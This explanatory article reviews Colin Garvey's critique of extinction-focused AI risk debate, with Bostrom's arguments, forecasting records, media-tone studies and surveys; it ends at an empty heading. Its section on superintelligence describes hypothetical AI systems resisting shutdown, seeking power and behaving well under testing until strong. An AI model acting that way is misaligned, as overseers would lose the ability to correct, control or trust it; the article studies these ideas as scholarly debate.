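# Colin Garvey's critique of how AI existential risk is framed

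## Who is Colin Garvey, and what view of AI risk does Garvey dispute?

Colin Garvey, who also publishes as Shunryu Colin Garvey, is an American scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the social-scientific study of how people make, govern and contest science and technology. In work published between 2018 and 2021, Garvey argued that debate about the risks of artificial intelligence had narrowed to one danger, human extinction, and one kind of remedy, technical safety research by experts. Garvey identifies seven kinds of risk, asks who creates and who bears each one, and wants the public to share in the decisions that lead to them.

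### Career and writings

According to The Mainichi's July 2021 profile, *American Buddhist priest, sociologist working for regional revitalization in Japan*, Garvey went to Niigata Prefecture after college to teach English in schools and took up Zen meditation there. He returned to the United States in 2012, where he earned a doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. His topic came from a 2014 editorial, co-written by the physicist Stephen Hawking, which warned that AI could have catastrophic consequences. Garvey set out to learn what the risks were, as he said in an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020). His advisor, Edward "Ned" Woodhouse, had studied why nuclear power and genetic engineering had not produced the disasters that earlier critics expected.

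After finishing the doctorate in 2019, Garvey spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, jointly at HAI and at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The output on AI is small, and several of the pieces run to only two or three pages. Going by the list that Garvey (2022), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives, the main texts are these:

- 2016: a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the history journal *ICON*.
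- February 2018: *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance* (2017), a two-page outline of the dissertation and the most compact statement of the critique. Garvey wrote it in 2017 and presented it the following February.
- February 2018: *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which applies Woodhouse's "intelligent trial and error", a method for governing risky technologies, to AI.
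- March 2018: *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), a history of American AI from 1956 to 1996 as a cycle of inflated claims and collapses.
- 2019: an editorial on "Terminator Syndrome", Garvey's name for the belief that negative, film-inspired news coverage causes public worry about AI.
- August 2019: the dissertation, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (2019).
- 2019: an article on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s and the international race that it set off.
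- 2020: a study of the tone of news coverage of AI, with Chandler Maskal.
- 2021: an article on Mortimer Taube, a largely forgotten critic of AI from the early 1960s, which Garvey summarised for fellow historians in *New Article on History of AI Criticism* (2021).
- 2021: a special issue of *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* with ten articles by other critics. Garvey edited it and announced it in *Introducing "AI & its Discontents"*.

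In May 2020 Garvey was turning the dissertation into a book, *Terminated? How Societies Can Avert the Coming AI Catastrophe*, which seems never to have come out. Stanford HAI's *Shunryu Colin Garvey*, a profile page from about early 2021, lists the manuscript as under review. Garvey's January 2022 CV lists it as "in preparation" again, with a new subtitle about strategic governance. *Shunryu Garvey*, an undated profile on the site of the reference manager Zotero, still describes a book about governing AI as in progress, and now gives a Zen temple in Niigata as Garvey's affiliation. The CV also lists four articles in preparation, including "Against AI Ethics". None of these seems to have been published either, and Garvey appears to have published nothing on AI risk since 2021. The work therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and does not assess later systems.

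### The argument from superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that people survive but can never end.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known case for placing AI in this class. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom thinks AI could become superintelligent fairly soon after it reaches human level, because a machine as good as humans at research could improve its own design, and each improvement would help with the next. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, describes the result as "almost omnipotent" in a sceptical review, *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014).

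Bostrom argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine would not necessarily be wise. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end, and a system can have any amount of it while pursuing something pointless, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne similarly write in *AI Safety* that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some of those goals might require destroying humanity.

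Bostrom expects the paper-clip machine to become dangerous by expanding beyond its factory, because of what he calls instrumental convergence. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and raw material, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off or rewritten its goal. So a capable planner would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, even if it was not designed to hate people. Much of the later philosophical argument depends on this step. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking and present it as a claim that holds under certain assumptions. Separate arguments are needed to show that AI systems might seek power, that they might get it, and that catastrophe would follow.

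If all this is true, people have to solve the problem of control before they build the machine, because they can't count on repairing a system that is able to prevent repairs. Testing helps less than one would hope, since a weak system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong.

That conclusion explains why technical research came to look like the main remedy. If the danger comes from the machine's goals, preventing it depends on how the machine is designed, which is work for computer scientists, mathematicians and a few philosophers. Their field, now called alignment, is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Societies usually make technology safer by having accidents and learning from them, but they can't do that if they never recover from the first serious accident.

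Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, gave a reason to fund the research. Part of the movement prioritizes existential risk, largely because so many future lives are at stake. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom cautiously estimated that 10^16 human lives are still to come if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. Very little that a charity can do for people now alive has an expected benefit that large. In the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on the problem, so each additional researcher was expected to make an unusually large difference. The calculation depends on counting possible future people as fully as present ones, and on somebody being able to tell that an intervention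 has changed the probability of extinction by one part in a hundred million.

One can prioritize preventing extinction without relying on the arithmetic. For example, Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

### What Garvey objects to

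Garvey's 2018 papers criticise the effect of Bostrom's argument on public discussion rather than its premises. Davis, by contrast, disputes one of the premises, denying that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine. Garvey sorts the public discussion into two camps: utopians, who see no risk at all, and dystopians, who see only existential risk. Garvey cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as an example of the first and Bostrom as an example of the second. Garvey argues that both camps leave the public with nothing to decide, since "either nothing needs to be done, or nothing can be done."

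The second half of that sentence is unfair to Bostrom, whose book argues at length for acting in time. Even Davis reports that Bostrom considers the moral design of a superintelligence "a top priority for mankind". Garvey was not alone in this. Soon after the book came out, Brundage observed in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that mischaracterizations of Bostrom's ideas and of those who endorsed them "abound".

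Garvey's narrower complaint is stronger. In his fieldwork at AI conferences and in interviews, he found that safety strategies dealt with technical questions and mostly ignored the economic, social and political settings in which people decide to build risky systems. Bostrom discusses races between rival developers and holds that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, but he spends far less time on who should decide whether anyone builds it.

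### Did 2014 set the terms?

According to Garvey, extinction came to dominate the discussion of AI risk because of how that discussion began. The field of AI had historically paid little attention to risk. Then, in 2014, Hawking published a series of op-eds about the existential danger, and others quickly followed. These "initial conditions" locked the conversation into a course that stifled more nuanced views, even as the press paid more attention. Economists would call this path dependence, in which an accident of early timing is hard to undo later.

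The dates fit reasonably well. The best-known of the op-eds, which Hawking wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, ran in *The Independent* in May 2014, a couple of months before Bostrom's book. But the concern did not spread only through Hawking. A PopMatters review of *Superintelligence*, *There's a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book That Presages the Possible Extinction of Humankind*, traces a debate among prominent scientists on Edge.org to remarks by Elon Musk, and those remarks to his reading of Bostrom. On that account, Bostrom's long philosophical argument shaped the debate as much as a celebrity's alarm did.

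The idea itself is much older than 2014. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines, and added the proviso that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for years, set out a version of the case in 2008. Garvey's source on the field's neglect of risk is James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about AI and the end of the human era published in 2013, a year before Hawking's op-eds. None of this refutes Garvey, whose claim concerns the AI profession and the press. Most of these writers worked outside the profession, and few of them had a mass audience before Hawking and Musk spoke up.

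The history in the 2018 paper is too simple, and Garvey gave a better one in a 2020 interview with Stanford HAI. He described widespread public deliberation about automation in the 1950s and 1960s and about AI in the 1980s, including panels on social impacts at the Association for Computing Machinery's main conference in 1984. People forgot these discussions each time AI fell out of favour. The new debate therefore began in 2014 without the people who had taken part in earlier ones, which helps explain how a few famous voices could dominate it.

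Garvey's two pages leave no room for evidence that they then locked the debate into this framing. Showing that would take something like a count of what newspapers and policymakers discussed before and after 2014. His own bibliography suggests that other risks still got attention. It includes a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, which he calls the most-cited figure in that debate, and a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into bias in criminal sentencing software. Extinction may have crowded out other subjects in the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, but people plainly continued to discuss them elsewhere.

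### Catastrophe without the Terminator

Garvey thinks the danger from AI is real, as the titles of Garvey's work show. The dissertation is called *Averting A.I. Catastrophe*, a title modeled on *Averting Catastrophe*, Woodhouse and Joseph Morone's 1986 book on regulating risky technologies. The planned book referred to "the coming AI catastrophe", and a 2020 conference talk was titled "Averting AI Doomsday".

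Garvey first treated extinction as a subject that crowded out other AI risks, and later listed it as one of them. In the paper written in 2017, Garvey proposed to go beyond existential threats and set "Terminator-like scenarios" aside. The paper listed seven dimensions of risk, beginning with military and ending with spiritual. In the dissertation two years later, existential risk is seventh and spiritual risk is no longer listed, though Garvey still spoke of "a profound kind of spiritual suffering" in 2020.

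Garvey also differs from Bostrom on the source of the danger. Bostrom attributes it to what a very capable goal-seeking machine would tend to do, largely regardless of who built it. In the dissertation, Garvey attributes the risks in all seven dimensions, including extinction, to the way a small group of experts makes decisions about AI research and development without the participation of most of the people at risk.

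## What does Garvey say the focus on extinction leaves out?

Garvey thinks that people who look only at extinction miss six other kinds of danger and what all seven have in common. Garvey's argument starts with the stories people tell about where AI is heading.

### "I'd better adapt"

In the 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, Garvey argues that utopian and dystopian stories about AI both encourage technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path to which society can only adapt. Some people say that market forces will bring smarter machines whatever anyone does, and others that building them is human destiny. Anyone who believes this can say little more than "I'd better adapt", and public discussion turns to how people should live with the effects of AI instead of which effects they want. Garvey thinks this helps the people who profit from AI, and that they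 use talk of inevitability for political ends.

Garvey's example is the AI race between the United States and China. Officials who say "we have no choice" can justify more spending on military AI without first debating whether to race. It is a good example because the belief can be self-fulfilling, since neither government will seek an agreement if both think one is impossible.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, made a similar criticism in 2025 for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems. They write that in many arguments about superintelligence, people guess that it will arrive, then treat the guess as settled and plan everything else around it. They would rather treat its arrival as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid.

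The charge of determinism fits some company leaders better than it fits people who fear extinction. Müller and Spielkamp's example of a pessimistic determinist is Yudkowsky, and they cite a 2023 article of his with "We Need to Shut it All Down" in the title. People don't demand a shutdown of something they consider inevitable. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), the source of the 10^16 lives figure, proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule would be pointless if nobody could change that probability.

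Still, one can believe that a risk is reducible without giving the public any say in whether to take it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. His models allow for progress in safety and consider only the interests of people who already exist, yet they often favour accepting a high probability of catastrophe. A surgeon normally asks the patient first, but Bostrom only works out what would be good for existing people. Garvey cares about whether they agree to the risk.

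### Seven kinds of risk

Garvey also objects that the all-good or all-bad framing "reduces AI to one thing". Asking whether AI is dangerous gets a yes or a no, but someone who asks about sentencing software can find out who chose to build it, who gains from it and who might go to prison for longer because of it. Garvey wants to ask such questions across many areas of life, and calls the resulting map the "AI risk horizon", a phrase used in the title of Garvey's 2018 paper.

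| Dimension | Garvey's examples |
|---|---|
| Military | Autonomous weapons under development in the United States, China and Russia; talk of an arms race |
| Political | The 2016 US election: partisan news feeds, "fake news" that groups spread with AI, and messages aimed at the voters who were easiest to manipulate |
| Economic | Loss of jobs to automation |
| Social | Bias that AI systems learn from human data, for example in criminal sentencing |
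| Environmental | None in 2018; a brief mention of ecological collapse in 2021 |
| Psychophysiological | None in 2018; in 2020, a warning about psychological suffering |
| Existential (in 2018, "spiritual") | Human extinction |

The evidence for these harms is uneven. The social example is the strongest, since a system that learns from records of biased decisions tends to repeat the bias. Garvey describes tools of manipulation in the 2016 election but doesn't show how many votes they changed. The evidence for AI's psychological and spiritual harms is weaker still. In 2020 Garvey pointed to "deaths of despair" and to rising suicide and depression among American teenagers, but gave no reason to think that AI had caused them.

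Another problem is that the map's dimensions overlap. Six of them describe the part of life in which a harm occurs, while "existential" describes how bad the harm is, so a war between autonomous weapons that killed everyone would be both military and existential. The overlap is larger under Bostrom's definition, which would plausibly also count an AI-backed tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as existential. Garvey's 2018 paper treats existential risk as extinction alone, so it separates existential risk from political risk more sharply than Bostrom does.

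### "One person's risk is another's profit"

In the dissertation, Garvey asks how scientists, developers, entrepreneurs, funders and users create risks, and whom they endanger. Garvey writes that "one person's risk is another's profit", and concludes that AI endangers most people while a minority of elites stand to gain enormously.

This is easiest to see in the economic dimension. Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its claims clerks with an AI system. The developer and the company's managers create the risk by deciding to sell and buy the system, and they and their shareholders take most of the profit. The clerks, who had no say in the decision, lose their wages, and the shops near the office lose customers. Policyholders may gain if competition forces the company to cut its prices, and some of the clerks may find better work. But the gains and losses mostly fall on different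 people, so the clerks can have good reason to object even if the gains outweigh the losses overall. Garvey told Stanford HAI that the major problems of this century are problems of "distribution, not production".

Garvey's 2018 paper cites two estimates of how many people are in the clerks' position. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of the US workforce at risk of automation, while Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% across OECD countries. Much of the gap comes from their methods. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while Arntz and her colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers do and found that many people in vulnerable occupations also do things that are hard to automate. Both studies estimated what machines could technically take over, not how much unemployment would result. Garvey concludes only that the gap shows how uncertain the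 experts are.

### What alignment can't fix

The insurance company's AI system may do exactly what its owner intends and still put the clerks out of work. Likewise, an autonomous weapon is well aligned if it reliably kills the people its commander selects. Better alignment doesn't help the clerks or the weapon's targets, and may make their position worse. These cases strongly support Garvey's claim that purely technical approaches to safety are insufficient.

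The dissertation traces even the risk of extinction to the "technocratic political structure" of decisions about AI research. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Even if the public elected a laboratory's board and every major decision went to a public hearing, engineers who didn't know how to give a very capable system the right goals could still build one with the wrong goals, because voting doesn't reveal what a neural network has learned. Democratic control might help indirectly, since voters who gain nothing from being first might insist on more testing or forbid the project. But someone would still have to solve the technical problem before anyone could build the system safely.

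Bostrom and his colleagues also consider distribution. In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) group the aims of long-term AI policy under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under allocation, they hold that everyone alive should share in the benefits, since everyone is exposed to the risk. This is close to Garvey's slogan turned into a rule. They differ more from Garvey on process, where they mainly want whoever governs the transition to be knowledgeable, wise and quick, while he wants the people at risk to take part.

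### Why extinction might come first anyway

Even if Garvey is right that there are seven kinds of risk, they don't necessarily deserve equal attention, and his seven-part map doesn't rank them. Bostrom ranks risks by their scope (how many people they affect), severity and probability. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much larger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps a billion years. By the same reasoning, mass unemployment is terrible, but a society can recover from it.

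Effective altruists who put extinction first rely on similar reasoning. Garvey's 2018 papers, dissertation abstract and 2020 interview do not mention effective altruism, so the contrast between Garvey and the movement is an inference from their positions.

Müller and Spielkamp do attack the movement by name. They object that its probabilities come from polling experts about something unprecedented, and that counting enough future people makes almost any guess outweigh the rights of people now alive. This is a fair objection to calculations that use figures like one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concedes that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for the most worrying scenarios, but argues that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. The case for prioritizing extinction risk doesn't always depend on future people, either. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion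 people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

Bostrom also limits his claim more than critics usually notice. He offers maxipok as a guide for "impersonal" altruism and grants that there are other moral ends. A donor with no prior commitments may reasonably put preventing extinction first, but a government has obligations to the clerks that it can't meet by funding research on superintelligence.

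Müller and Spielkamp also argue that human rights violations could erode democracy, that eroded democracies could fail to coordinate, and that this failure could keep them from stopping an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they admit the argument needs empirical research. If they are right, even people who rank risks by scale have reason to work on the political risks Garvey raises.

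### Catastrophe through politics and the economy

Some researchers who worry about existential risk have come to a similar view. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Krueger, who wants preventing extinction to be an overriding priority, is a co-author.

They start by observing that economies and states serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits can ignore its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can use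 the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more people. Culture could also serve people less well once machines produce and spread most of it. In the end, people might be unable to influence anything important, or even to secure basic necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues say that around 60% of US GDP has paid for labour for over a century, and they expect that share to fall towards zero if AI replaces human labour. They also write that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient", which is almost what Garvey wrote in 2018.

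Other researchers worry about AI-enabled coups. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explained the mechanism in a 2026 interview with Gultasli, *Tom Davidson*. Today a leader needs many soldiers and officials to carry out an illegal order, and they can refuse or stall. AI systems built for "complete obedience" would remove this check. Davidson also thinks that companies may keep their strongest systems for internal use, leaving perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. Alignment with the user's intentions would make such a coup easier.

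These scenarios bring politics and economics into the study of existential risk, but they can still be criticised as deterministic. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that we should expect people to organise and fight back, and the path to change as a result. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies that grow rich from AI will use their wealth to shape both government policy and public opinion, weakening the usual means of resistance at the same time. It is an open question whether that would happen faster than people could organise, and Jedlička is right that the scenario tends to assume it would.

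Experts worry about more than extinction. Those surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. The survey counted financial loss and harm to privacy as well as deaths, so "catastrophic" there is much broader than "existential".

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

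If warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns, people who read them should worry less about bias or jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about threats to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious various outcomes would be, and in the third, they rated all of these.

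The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

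In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study found no such effect, but its participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one for each kind of outcome. Seeing the full list may have reminded people of harms that the headlines had distracted them from. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but the evidence is mostly against it.

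Garvey's claim was about how a public debate developed over several years, and an experiment in which people spend a few minutes reading five headlines can't test that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Critics often say that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation that reverses cause and effect: ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

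Müller and Spielkamp base their case on institutions. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, a figure from a 2023 overview on the forum LessWrong. This figure doesn't show that work on present harms lost money, because a foundation that ranks causes by scale might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics. Their evidence of political access is more specific. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp call this direct influence, but they don't identify any decision that Heinrich made differently because of it.

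## Why does Garvey not want experts alone to define AI risk?

In the dissertation, Garvey warns that people who rely on technical experts to define risk will adopt the experts' hype and narrow focus on technology. In other writings, Garvey gives three reasons to distrust these experts: AI researchers benefit from what they forecast, misjudge the public, and forget their field's critics.

### The promises of 1958

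Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, starts with predictions that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, published in 1958. They wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. They added that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that this was "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty as scientists to alert society's leaders to something only a decade away.

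The US Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. ARPA became the main funder of AI research through the booms of the 1960s and the 1980s. Garvey credits the predictions with getting ARPA's attention. They may have helped, but ARPA didn't open its computing office until 1962, and the office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, already had ambitious ideas about computers.

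The end of the boom is better evidence of how funding affected forecasts. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled that his colleagues had promised ARPA far too much and felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". In the early 1970s the agency cut some contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Funding could have encouraged such promises without anyone lying, because a researcher who sincerely expected slow progress would lose the grant to one who expected fast progress.

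### "A threat is just as good as a promise"

Simon's student Edward Feigenbaum wanted to revive AI with expert systems, programs that apply the specialized knowledge of experts such as chemists or doctors. Funders no longer believed promises about AI, but Japan's trade ministry was planning the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million programme to build new computers and AI software. The project drew loosely on Feigenbaum's work, and he advised its planners. At the launch conference in Tokyo in 1981, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

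Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck set out the warning in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They argued that knowledge would soon matter more than raw materials to a nation's wealth. In their view, Japan had to dominate the knowledge industry because it had few raw materials, so its project was a bid to become the world's leading industrial power. They called a large American project essential to national defence. Garvey points out that the Japanese were doing basic research and had no plans for commercial products.

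The United States responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium of 13 companies, and with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years. Britain started the $500 million Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT, worth $1.5 billion over five years. Feigenbaum later said that his book "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing. The book can't have prompted all of these programmes, since the American companies founded their consortium and a British committee proposed what became Alvey in 1982, before the book was published. Fear of Japan was already a major reason for these efforts, and Feigenbaum made use of it.

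Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out in a 1983 review that Simon and Newell had said 25 years earlier that nearly the same goals were close to being achieved. Expert systems disappointed their buyers, and the second boom was over by about 1990. American computer scientists then called the Japanese project a failure, but according to Garvey they never held the Western programmes to the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

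Garvey saw the pattern again in the race with China. In a 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, he said that big technology companies were convincing officials to spend more on military AI, and that decades of cold war over AI would be "a race to the bottom". He had been less dismissive at the end of his 2018 history, where he conceded that the Chinese threat "may have some substance behind it" because a government plan aimed at "world domination in AI by 2030". The plan actually speaks of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation, so Garvey overstated the threat a little, as he accuses Feigenbaum of doing. Still, both of his remarks can be true, because a rival's programme can be real and also be a convenient way to promote one's own.

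### What if the forecasters are right?

A forecast can be true even if somebody profits from it. Simon and Newell were badly wrong about the date but right about what machines could eventually do. Their chess champion arrived in 1997, 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Their theorem, important by any standard, has arrived too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A day after the proof's release, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

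Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

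The errors were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like one of them was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted success of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

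This is awkward for Garvey, who treats exaggeration as AI insiders' typical mistake. But 18 months is a short test, and even in that time some enthusiasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of a rapid takeoff to superintelligence and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record suggests that insiders' interests are a poor guide even to the direction of their errors. A researcher answering a survey has different incentives from an executive raising money, but Garvey calls both "experts".

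Todd's scores are a good reason not to ask the public when AI will be able to do a claims clerk's job. But skill at forecasting doesn't settle what the insurance company owes the clerk, or how large a chance of disaster is worth taking for faster medical research, because those questions depend on what people value and what they will put up with. People who underestimate what AI can do may accept a risk they don't understand, so a public that wants to decide for itself still needs good forecasts, many of which will have to come from people who gain from the answer.

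### Who has Terminator Syndrome?

Garvey's second reason is that experts misunderstand why people worry about AI. In the dissertation, he describes AI scientists and entrepreneurs who long blamed public concern on ignorance and an unscrupulous press. With Chandler Maskal, he tested part of this belief, the Terminator Syndrome. The term refers to the experts' belief rather than the public's fear. A scientist who thinks a film has frightened people will want to correct them and will see little point in listening to them.

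In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) used a Google program to rate how positive or negative the wording of AI news coverage was from 1956 to 2018. Their sources included *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC. They found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. According to the journal's announcement on Medical Xpress (2020), most of it was positive.

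Other studies had reached a similar result by different means. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid people online to rate 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports on a small sample of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, of which 78 were positive and four were negative.

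However, tone scores are crude. In *GEG*, the GDELT Project compared Google's program with older methods that count emotional words, using 69 million news articles. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.5, so even the strongest accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the scores. Google's program and GDELT's basic measure agreed just over 90% of the time on the simpler question of whether an article was positive or negative. Garvey and Maskal's broad conclusion is therefore safer than any claim about how positive the coverage was.

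Even a perfect tone score would leave much of the syndrome untested. A cheerful report on an autonomous weapon may score well, while a hopeful one about detecting tumours may score badly because it is full of words like "cancer" and "death". An average also gives no extra weight to the one frightening story that everybody remembers. The experts also believe that coverage causes worry, which counting articles cannot test. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that this belief has some truth, since a few headlines about extinction made readers slightly more inclined to think AI could cause it.

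The period Garvey and Maskal studied ends four years before ChatGPT, and studies of later coverage disagree:

| Source | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* | 24,827 articles in English, 2018–2023 | 66% neutral, 28% positive |
| Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* | 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets | Tone slightly more negative over time; talk of the future more positive |
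| A global study cited in *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) | Headlines | Mostly neutral; more negative than positive |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. About one in eight of the texts that Xian and colleagues collected came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and these are rarely negative about new products. Xian and colleagues found US national newspapers less positive than local and specialized outlets, a group that includes the press-release services. Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and so missed articles that mention only ChatGPT. Headlines may also be harsher than the stories under them. Garvey and Maskal's result is good evidence about the period they studied, but not about the news in 2026.

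Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. This suggests that films about killer robots don't explain the public's concern.

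Experts' views have also changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Garvey's description of a profession that laughs off public fear was fair at the time, but it no longer fits many AI researchers.

### The critic nobody remembers

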